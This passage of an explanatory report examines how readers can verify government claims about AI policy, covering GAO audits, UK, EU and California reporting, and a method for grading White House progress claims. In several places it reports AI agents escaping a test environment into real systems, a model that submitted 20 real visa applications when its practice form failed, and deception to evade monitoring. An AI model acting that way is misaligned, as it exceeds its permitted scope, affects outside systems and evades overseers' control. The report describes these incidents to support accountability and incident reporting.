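GAO warned that its 13 cases can't represent all federal AI purchases. It had stronger evidence that none of the four agencies required staff to record lessons, because it drew on the agencies' policies as well as the cases. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change those policies. DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026, so a reviewer can now ask to see the new version.

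### Inferring AI use from public documents

Researchers without access to contracts can look for traces of AI in what governments publish. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, collected 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. They compared documents from 2021, before AI writing tools were widespread, with documents from 2024 to April 2026.

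They used Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a document into passages and estimates what fraction of the text AI wrote. In 2021, the average estimate was close to zero for every source. By 2026, four of the ten sources, the first four in the table below, showed statistically significant signs of AI writing.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share of text flagged | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
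| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| US Federal Register documents that mention AI | 86 | 1% | 0–3% |

The 10% figure for *Military Review* could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every article or all of one article in ten. It also doesn't show that the army supplied the AI. The essays are written by serving officers and researchers, and the journal says their views aren't necessarily the army's. Some of these writers may have used a chatbot at home.

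The study doesn't measure the detector's error rates on these documents. The 2021 results are a rough check for false alarms, since almost anything flagged that year must be a false alarm. The highest average that year was about 1%, for China's internet regulator, so false alarms alone probably don't explain averages of 10% or more. But the 2021 documents can't show how much AI writing the detector misses, especially when someone has edited it. Independent evidence of the detector's accuracy in Chinese is also limited.

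Small samples are another problem. The researchers found no sign of AI writing at the White House science office, but they had only five of its documents from 2026. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, AI could still have helped write up to 45% of the office's output.

Pangram's maker also helped fund the study. The researchers disclosed this and cited independent evaluations of the detector, but someone with no tie to the company should repeat the work with another tool.

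The method is most useful for deciding what to investigate. If an agency listed no AI writing tools but the detector flagged a fifth of its text, a journalist would have good reason to ask why. But the result wouldn't show whether the agency had tested the tools or kept sensitive data out of them.

### Inspectors general, Congress and outside researchers

Most large agencies have an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within and reports to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general can demand the agency's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. They also evaluate their agency's computer security every year, so many already have staff who could check a claim about software repairs. An inspector general can investigate a single agency in more depth than GAO usually can, but may not notice that other agencies have the same problem.

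Congressional committees can subpoena documents, question officials in public and cut an agency's budget, but the majority party decides when to use these powers, and each member gets only a few minutes at a hearing. Committees are often most useful when they follow up an auditor's work. The Small Business Administration had agreed to GAO's recommendation to set up procedures for listing its AI uses, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open. A House bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the agency to carry it out and send two committees a plan within 45 days.

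Outside researchers have no right to see anything unpublished, but they can choose their own questions and publish quickly. GAO's findings on agencies' lists of AI uses echoed earlier Stanford research and press reports, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*. The Stanford researchers had published a year before GAO. GAO's auditors could add the unpublished entries and the agencies' explanations.

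### Checking secret work

An official who says the evidence for a claim is classified has neither supported nor weakened the claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that an agency finished a secret test on time. If officials would call the results classified whether or not the agency had finished, the reader should still think the chance is 60%. Agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm or deny that a record exists. When the evidence for a requirement is secret, the right status is "not publicly verifiable", whether or not the agency seems trustworthy.

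By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Inspectors general at the intelligence agencies can examine classified files, and GAO has auditors with security clearances. But the president can prevent GAO from suing for records on foreign intelligence, so GAO largely depends on agencies' cooperation to see them. The Secretary of Defense can stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security, though the inspector general must then tell Congress.

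These people usually can't tell the public what they have seen. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir", and then, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong but couldn't say so. The public learned the truth three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's collection of telephone records.

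An unclassified summary can help if someone independent writes it. For instance, the NSA's inspector general could examine the test of AI hacking skills that Trump ordered in June 2026, then report in a one-page summary whether the test existed by the 1 August deadline and how many models officials had tested. The inspector general should also disclose whether they saw the original results or only a briefing, and none of these details would help a developer cheat on the test.

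GAO's review of the infrastructure risk assessments published totals without naming the sectors, which was enough to show readers that the assessments had serious gaps. A summary written by the agency under review would be another self-report, but a false one would be risky for the agency if cleared auditors could compare it with the files.

### Weaknesses of the people who check

Inspectors general are easier to remove than their role suggests. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Defense Department, the health department and the Small Business Administration. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the eight who had sued. Ronald Reagan also removed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981,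 before Congress added these protections, but he later rehired some.

The inspectors general's offices kept working after the dismissals, and career auditors still produce most of the reports. The greater danger is that a new inspector general who could be fired without warning may avoid starting audits that would embarrass the president. Readers would have trouble noticing that an audit was never started.

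A president can't dismiss the head of GAO, who serves a 15-year term. But GAO depends on Congress for money. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget by about half, although Congress didn't adopt the cut.

Slow audits can also be out of date by the time they are published. GAO began its first audit of the AI lists in April 2022 and published it in December 2023, six weeks after Biden signed his AI order. Every agency had met the requirement to appoint a "responsible AI official", but the order had by then replaced that post with a chief AI officer. The acquisitions audit covered 13 systems, including two FEMA tools that DHS said it had retired by February 2026, two months before the audit was published. For one of these tools, which analysed disaster damage, the audit's main text still describes FEMA as having recently extended its use of the supplier for a year.

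Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing short interim findings. They would have less time to correct their own mistakes, but an agency could, for example, fix a faulty template before other agencies filled it in.

Outside reviewers also have ties that can affect their judgment. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers who tracked Biden's order, also served on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee role gave him useful knowledge of government and a possible reason to be lenient, although the tracker often disagreed with the White House. Reviewers should disclose their funders and government roles, and publish the evidence for each rating so readers who distrust them can check it.

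## How do Britain, the European Union and California report on themselves?

Britain has published the fullest progress report of the three, but the government chose what to include and scored itself. The European Union (EU) set firm deadlines in its AI law, and most member states missed one of the first deadlines. California's law requires yearly reports from three state bodies, but the first aren't due until January 2027. None of the three governments has to show that its actions have made people safer.

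### Britain's score of 38 out of 50

In January 2025 the British government committed to 50 recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mainly about economic growth. A year later, in its update *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), it reported meeting 38 of them, or 76%. It also launched a dashboard showing the status of each action. The prime minister's data science team built the dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* That team is outside the department responsible for the plan, but it has much the same reason to want a high score.

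The update doesn't define "met", and it describes the score in two ways. In her foreword, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, wrote that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions". The introduction says the government had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". Under the second wording, an action could count as met once officials had done what they promised, even if they had promised less than the recommendation called for.

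Progress on regulation was below the average. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations in that area.

Few of the update's claims concern safety and security, and these are mostly about money, activity and plans.

| What the government reported | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|
| £240 million for the AI Security Institute | Resources |
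| More than 100 researchers at the institute | Resources |
| 30 frontier models (the most advanced AI models) tested | Activity |
| A research programme on secure AI computing | Activity |
| A roadmap for independent checks on AI products | Output |
| An £11 million fund for such checks, opening in spring 2026 | Resources not yet awarded |
| Regulators to publish plans and report every year | A promise |

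The 30 tests are an achievement, but the update doesn't give the number of models the institute could have tested. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused. The 2026 update doesn't show whether this had changed, or how often developers fixed the problems the institute found.

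### What the minister told Parliament

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament a more candid account on 7 September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents had done things their operators never intended, including breaking out of a test environment and getting into real systems. In his written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he acknowledged that one incident had happened at the government's own AI Security Institute, and said the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. The January update contains nothing comparable about the government's own failures.

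Narayan described the government's response mostly by listing spending: £115 million for programmes on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents, £210 million for the security of public services, and £90 million for resilience in the wider economy. He gave MPs no measure for judging a year later whether the £415 million of spending had worked.

He admitted that the organisations affected by each incident "had met cyber security standards in their jurisdictions". The government is passing a bill that will require essential services to manage cyber threats. If the government later reports that nearly all of them comply, readers will have reason to ask whether compliance would have stopped any of the summer's incidents.

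Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether their voluntary safety commitments were still enough. His statement didn't directly answer either question. He may have answered them in his reply to her, which she had requested by 18 September.

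### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November a different group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten "critical gaps" in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour, the governing party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the findings as partisan.

The committee's inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former AI company employees, followed by the companies and government officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Members agreed the report four weeks later, whereas a GAO audit often takes more than a year. But they relied on witnesses and written submissions, which can reveal a missing legal power more easily than a badly run programme.

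The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. That cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that a company will act if the institute considers a model dangerous and the company doesn't.

These findings are consistent with the score of 38 out of 50. The government never promised in its growth plan to give the institute legal powers, so it could have completed all 50 actions without closing any of these gaps.

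The first gap on the committee's list is that Britain hasn't defined which harms it is trying to prevent or how much risk is acceptable. This gap may matter most for future progress reports, because without a threshold for acceptable risk, officials can't show that risk is low enough, even if they can report that it has fallen.

The government hasn't formally replied to *Guardrails for growth*, but it isn't late. It has two months to respond to another AI report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), according to Parliament's page for that report. The same period for *Guardrails for growth* ends on 18 January 2027.

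Ministers have commented on some of the gaps. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a committee of MPs four principles for AI, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models on 6 December.

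| Gap | What ministers have said since the report |
|---|---|
| No legal power to get access to models | Reynolds opposes a British law requiring independent tests |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Burnham wants independent experts to check developers, perhaps from inside their laboratories |
| No duty to report incidents | Burnham wants developers to report incidents rapidly |
| No power to restrict or halt a model's use | Burnham wants people to be able to intervene when AI goes wrong |

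Burnham offered his principles as the start of an international conversation, which Britain will lead as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. They aren't promises to legislate. If a later report lists independent verification as "accepted", readers should check whether that means a law, an international agreement or only a principle.

Reynolds's objection is serious. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and he fears that a British law could leave the country without access to them, including the ones it needs for defence. But when a government relies on companies' cooperation and they can redact evidence, the public has to trust them about what was left out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence.

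### What happens when a department disappears

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for the January update, but the government had abolished the department by September. Narayan now works for both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Keir Starmer, who wrote the update's other foreword, is no longer prime minister.

The plan's 12 unmet actions therefore need new owners. Unless someone publishes a list of who took over each one, a new department can quietly drop an action or start counting again from a more convenient date. The UK Government's page for the dashboard shows no update since 29 January, though officials may have changed the dashboard itself.

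Reorganising government doesn't always disrupt its work. The AI Security Institute, founded under Rishi Sunak in 2023, has continued under two more prime ministers, and Burnham has credited Sunak with creating it. Readers can check at the plan's second anniversary, in January 2027, whether the new departments still report on the same 50 actions.

### The European Union's missed deadline

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the law. Each needed at least one authority to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems and at least one to police the systems on sale. The requirement is unusually clear, and every government had the same task and deadline, so compliance should be easy to score.

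Most of the governments missed the deadline. The exact count depends on what "named" means, because a minister can announce a regulator months before the national parliament gives it powers, and the government may notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, on a third date. For someone harmed by an AI system, the date that matters is when the regulator could first investigate and impose a fine. A good tracker would show all three dates for each country.

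The Commission acknowledged the delays in November 2025, when it proposed amending the Act. It cited them as one reason to postpone the rules on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Most of those rules were due to apply from August 2026, and it proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, it proposed moving the date from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.

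The technical standards companies needed weren't ready, which gave the Commission another good reason for delay. But the member states had to agree to the change, so governments that had missed one deadline were helping to decide whether to postpone others. Moving a deadline also makes it easy to make the record look better. An authority that is ready in 2027 could be "on time" under the new rules and still two years late under the original law, so reviewers should list both dates.

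The Act also requires member states to report on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The first reports were due by August 2025, and more are due every two years. The Commission must consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. By August 2028 it must evaluate how well supervision is working, and by August 2029 it must publish a full review of the Act, with another every four years.

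These duties are stronger than Britain's because a new government can't decide not to report. But the Act requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the authorities' resources, the penalties they impose, the state of technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. None of these shows whether fewer people are being harmed. The Commission also enforces the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so it will be reviewing its own work in that area.

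### California's first reports

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies, makes developers report certain safety incidents, and requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also requires three state bodies to report every year.

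| State body | Subject of its yearly report |
|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents it has reviewed |
| Attorney General | Whistleblower reports the office has reviewed |
| Department of Technology | Whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers |

The Department of Technology must finish its first assessment by 1 January 2027. The other two bodies must produce reports "beginning" on that date, so it would be harder to call a report published in March late. Another state agency has until January 2027 to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, according to Lawfare, but its main purpose is to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power.

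Readers could easily misunderstand the first incident report. The Office of Emergency Services must combine the report's information, remove names, and leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

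Some of the incidents that Narayan described to Parliament might therefore not qualify. If the office reports no incidents in January, that could mean that there were no serious incidents, that companies didn't report them, or that they fell outside the definition. The office could help by publishing both how many reports it received and how many met the definition.

Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the reporting could become a formality unless the office analyses the summaries and shares what it learns. The law doesn't require the yearly incident report to cover these summaries.

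In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out the law. The title describes the approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. *Trust but Verify* supports the law as a "critical first step", but concludes that California "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning that the state needs more people and organisations that can test models and judge companies' evidence. It also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

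The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was harsher a year earlier. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This fairly describes the law as written. A company can be fined for breaking its own published safety plan, but nobody has to inspect its records or repeat its tests to find out whether it did.

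The Carnegie study is more hopeful because it describes what California could build. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office. Another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study and had earlier helped draft America's AI Action Plan, is now at OpenAI. All three moved after finishing their work on the study, but the state will clearly have to compete for a small number of experts with the companies it checks.

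### How the three compare

| | Britain | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report? | Ministers and civil servants | Member states and the Commission | Three state bodies |
| Does the law fix its content? | No | Partly | Yes, in broad terms |
| Must someone independent respond? | No, but the government is expected to answer committees | No | No |
| Does it measure outcomes? | Not in the plan's score | The Act doesn't require it | Partly, through incident counts |

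In Britain, ministers decide what to report and when, which is the system's main weakness. Its strength is that MPs can publish their own findings and expect a written answer. The government can reject every recommendation, but it has to give reasons, which MPs can cite a year later. In the EU and California, the reports go to legislatures that are free to ignore them. The EU's board of national representatives does discuss the reports on staffing, but its members come from the governments that wrote those reports.

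When the law specifies what a government report must contain, officials find it harder to leave out bad news, and California has done this most. But lawmakers also have to choose the right content. California's Office of Emergency Services could comply fully for years without revealing whether companies' safety practices work, because the law only requires it to report on incidents.

Britain may already have the figures for a better measure. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. He didn't give the numbers, and better detection or reporting may explain some of the rise. If the centre published the number of reports every month, using a fixed definition, along with the number of attacks that succeeded, MPs could compare these figures with what the £415 million was meant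 to achieve.

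## How would a reader grade a new report, claim by claim?

A reader can grade most reports with public documents and a spreadsheet, starting from the government's instructions rather than the report. Of five security claims in a January 2026 White House report, one holds up well. The other four make mostly true statements about money, launches and signatures, but also claim benefits for which the White House gave little or no evidence. Readers can use the same method to set a fair test for the Super Intelligence Force before it reports in February 2027.

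### The procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a reader who begins with the report will grade only what officials chose to mention.

1. Find the mandate's exact words, and check whether they bind anyone.
2. Split the mandate into requirements.
3. Match each claim to a requirement. A claim that matches none may be true, but it earns no credit towards the mandate.
4. List the requirements that the report leaves out.
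5. Classify each claim as an activity, an output or an outcome, and split any claim that combines them.
6. Look for evidence stronger than the agency's own word, starting with the report's links.
7. Record the status, and separately record how confident the grader is in it.
8. Check whether the action is still in force.

Confidence needs its own column because two requirements can both be marked "complete" on very different evidence. Readers can check a published rule themselves, but they must trust an official's description of a secret document. For a requirement marked "not publicly verifiable", confidence depends on how thoroughly the grader searched. A records request that found nothing justifies much more confidence than a ten-minute search.

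### What the "Year One" report leaves out

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights: Year One* (2026) after Trump's first year back in office. Michael Kratsios, the office's director, wrote in the foreword that it "highlights wins", so nobody should expect it to list failures. Even so, OSTP wrote only that agencies "have been implementing priority actions" from the AI Action Plan. It gave no count and didn't claim that agencies had finished everything, as Biden's White House had claimed in October 2024.

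A reader who looks up the mandates will immediately find one mistake. OSTP wrote that Trump revoked Biden's AI order with Executive Order 14179, but he had revoked it three days earlier with Order 14148. Third-party labels need checking too. AGORA labels the Action Plan as "enacted" by the federal government, although the plan is only advice.

OSTP's most important omission is its own missed deadline. Trump's order on biological research required OSTP to replace the DNA screening rules, and by January 2026 the replacement was five months late. In the report's biotechnology chapter, OSTP described the order but not the overdue task.

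In the AI chapter, OSTP didn't mention the plan's recommendation that DHS set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. It also made no claim about testing AI models for national security risks. An omission doesn't prove that nothing happened. The Commerce Department, for example, had published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025. According to the Wilson Center, Kratsios told a House committee in the same month as the report that the plan had three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Security was not among them, which may explain why OSTP wrote so little about it.

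### Five claims, graded

| Claim | Requirement | Evidence OSTP linked to | Grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems in a government contest found 86% of planted software flaws and patched 68% of those, and all seven finalists released their systems | None named | The contest's archive | Supported, high confidence | Different counts in the archive, or systems that nobody can download |
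| The National Science Foundation funded eight teams to secure open-source software, which "protects Americans' privacy" | None named | The foundation's announcement | Funding: supported, high confidence. Privacy: not publicly verifiable | Flaws the teams repaired in widely used software |
| A new process for approving cloud services cut waits "from months to weeks" and cleared the backlog | None named | The announcement of the launch | Launch: supported, high confidence. Speed: not publicly verifiable | Waiting times and backlog before and after |
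| The Energy Department launched an initiative against AI-enabled attacks on energy systems | The Action Plan in general, published a month later | A budget document | Partly supported, low confidence | Contracts, or a tool that a power company uses |
| Trump's order on biological research will "drastically reduce" the potential for laboratory incidents | The order itself | The order | Signing: supported, high confidence. Fewer incidents: not publicly verifiable | Grants that agencies stopped, and incident counts before and after |

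Only the last claim refers to a binding instruction, so the grades mostly show whether the claims are true, not whether agencies did what they were told.

The contest claim is the strongest because it rests on a measured test result with a known total, which is rare in a government progress report. The organisers planted the flaws themselves, so they could tell which ones the AI systems had missed. The competing teams also had good reason to challenge a wrong score.

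But the second percentage is ambiguous. The 68% could be a share of the flaws the teams found, in which case they found and patched about 58% of all the planted flaws (86% × 68%), or it could be a share of all the planted flaws. The contest's archive should show which is correct.

Credit for the contest also belongs to both administrations, because it took two years and began under Biden. OSTP presented a repair to SQLite3, a popular database program, as part of the August 2025 final. But the team's own account, which OSTP linked to, describes a repair made in the semifinal a year earlier, before Trump took office. The test result is still impressive, but a reader shouldn't count the whole contest as progress in Trump's first year, or assume that the systems would do as well on flaws that nobody had planted.

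The open-source claim is right about the money, but it also claims an outcome that was very unlikely by January. Eight grants of up to $1.5 million each total at most $12 million, which could pay for useful repairs. But the foundation announced them on 29 September 2025, less than four months before the report, so the teams had barely had time to start.

The claim about cloud services has a similar problem with dates. OSTP linked to the General Services Administration's announcement of the new process, FedRAMP 20x, which was published on 24 March 2025, too early to contain any results. The claim may still be true, and the agency could easily support it with figures. But faster approval doesn't necessarily mean better security, because officials might have automated slow checks or dropped some. A reader would also need to know how many serious flaws turned up in services after approval.

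OSTP described the Energy Department's initiative as "consistent with" the Action Plan, which is defensible because a programme can be consistent with a later plan. But the department launched the initiative in June 2025, before the White House published the plan on 23 July, so the launch can't count as progress on the plan. The plan's recommendations on securing AI and infrastructure are also mainly for other departments. A budget document is better evidence of a department's intentions than of its completed work.

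The final step, checking whether an action is still in force, matters more as a report ages. OSTP listed a year's access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency, under deals that the General Services Administration announced in August 2025. Anyone who quotes that claim in December 2026 should first check whether the government renewed the deals.

### Setting the test for the Super Intelligence Force

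Graders should write their test before a report appears, so that they can't adjust it based on whether they like the report. They have a good chance to do this with the Super Intelligence Force.

A reader would first check the report's date. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force's 120 days began when it formally adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. The report is therefore due by 12 February 2027, 11 days later than if the 120 days had started with Trump's announcement.

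The tasks come partly from the charter and partly from what the leaders agreed at their first meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes who is responsible for what. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross were to run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Cairncross left the government in November, so the report should name whoever took over his part of that work.

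| Task | What would show an output | What would show an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI's risks and opportunities | A dated report that gives each recommendation an owner and a deadline | Agencies carry out the recommendations, and a measured risk falls |
| Build an incident-reporting system | Written rules on what developers must report, to whom and how soon | The government learns of incidents sooner, and fewer of them affect outside systems |
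| Recommend a stronger federal response | A list of existing legal powers and the gaps between them | Officials contain incidents faster |
| Follow up the companies' accord | The checks each company has agreed to, and who carries them out | Independent audits find fewer serious failures |
| Commission a study from the president's science advisers | A study that rates both the likelihood and the harm of each risk | Agencies change their priorities, and later tests show better defences |

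Demanding outcomes after 120 days would be unreasonable. A good February report would list the outputs, a baseline for each outcome and a date for measuring it again. Without baselines, it would be very hard to tell in 2028 whether the task force had achieved anything.

The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, so it could meet its deadline without publishing anything. If the White House announces that Trump has received the report but doesn't release it, graders should mark the contents "not publicly verifiable".

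### Is incident reporting required?

The incident-reporting system will probably be the hardest part to grade. It grew out of an episode at Anthropic, described by Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

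Anthropic told the State Department about the incidents on 8 October. The next day, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House was demanding disclosure of such incidents. Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalties for companies that fail to comply. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force also has no authority from Congress.

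A week after the demand, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten practices, including notifying the government, and describes all ten as voluntary. If the task force writes in February that developers "must" report incidents, readers should ask which law requires it and what happens to a company that doesn't report them. Without good answers, "partial" would be a fair grade.

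The visa case could still supply a first baseline for how quickly the government learns of incidents. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, so Anthropic told the department at least 130 days after the first application and at least 38 days after the last. The delay from discovery to report would be much shorter if Anthropic discovered the applications only in October. The task force should publish both the time from event to discovery, which shows how well a company monitors its models, and the time from discovery to report, which shows how promptly it reports incidents.

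### Who else will contribute

Gold reported that the science advisers will study cyber threats (including those to critical infrastructure), biological risks, technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The advisers have better access than most outsiders. The White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the order that governs their work, requires agencies to give them scientific and technical information on request, as far as the law permits.

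Their study won't be an audit, though. Trump's appointees to the council include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe*. Kratsios, whose office wrote the "Year One" report, co-chairs it. The members know a great deal about AI, but several lead companies that stricter rules could affect. A careful reader would give more weight to findings that go against the members' interests, and check whether anyone without such ties reviewed the rest.

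The accord raises a similar problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. An "audit" could mean an outside team with access to a company's records, or a few employees filling in a checklist. The task force should say which it means before it counts audits.

The Associated Press reported that Trump also promised the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with others, including the government. A list of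 meetings would show that the consultation took place, but the task force would have to identify something it changed as a result to show that the consultation mattered.

### Why two fair readers can disagree

Two fair-minded readers can grade the same evidence differently. One might accept the budget document as proof that the Energy Department launched its initiative, since a department is unlikely to describe an imaginary programme to Congress. Another might reply that departments often request money for work they haven't begun. A short written rule would settle the matter by treating a budget request as evidence of a plan and requiring a contract, a named manager or a product as evidence of a launch.

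Counting incidents is even more open to interpretation. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident partly as "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". One reader might count the visa applications because the model left its practice form for a real government website, while another might exclude them as not "significant" because they did no damage. Readers who include them could count one incident for the single underlying failure, two for the two separate months in which it happened, or 20 for the 20 applications.

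An official could make incidents appear to fall by 95% by switching from counting applications to counting failures. A sensible rule would be to count each underlying failure once, list the number of actions beside it, and recalculate earlier years whenever the method changes.

Some published reviews also disagree because they use different definitions. GovCIO Media described several of the Action Plan's recommendations as operational programmes after a year, while the Wilson Center confirmed only seven recommendations as complete. Both can be right, because an agency can be running a programme long before it has done everything the plan recommended.

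Written rules work best with double scoring, in which two people grade every claim independently before comparing answers. Suppose they grade 20 claims, with these invented results.

| | Reader B: complete | Reader B: not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: complete | 9 | 3 |
| Reader A: not complete | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 15 of the 20 claims, or 75%. But they would sometimes agree even if they graded at random. Reader A marked 60% of the claims complete and Reader B marked 55%, so chance alone would produce this much agreement:

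(60% × 55%) + (40% × 45%) = 51%

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the effect of chance:

(75% − 51%) ÷ (100% − 51%) ≈ 0.49

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these readers are only about halfway between the two. They should review the five claims they graded differently, find the rule that was missing or unclear, and add or clarify it. Then they should grade a new set of claims, because agreement on the old set might just reflect their discussion. If they still disagree about a claim, they can publish both grades with their reasons.

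Double scoring takes roughly twice the work, and reviewers don't always finish it before they publish. AGORA, for example, has a second editor check its summaries, but it labelled its summary of the Action Plan "awaiting validation". Such a label is much better than none, because readers can see that only one person has checked the work.

Agreement between graders doesn't prove that the grades are right. Two people who both trust the White House, or both distrust it, may agree on nearly everything and make the same mistakes, so it is better to choose graders who disagree about the president. Removing the president's and the agency's names before grading can also help, although graders will often be able to guess both from the subject.
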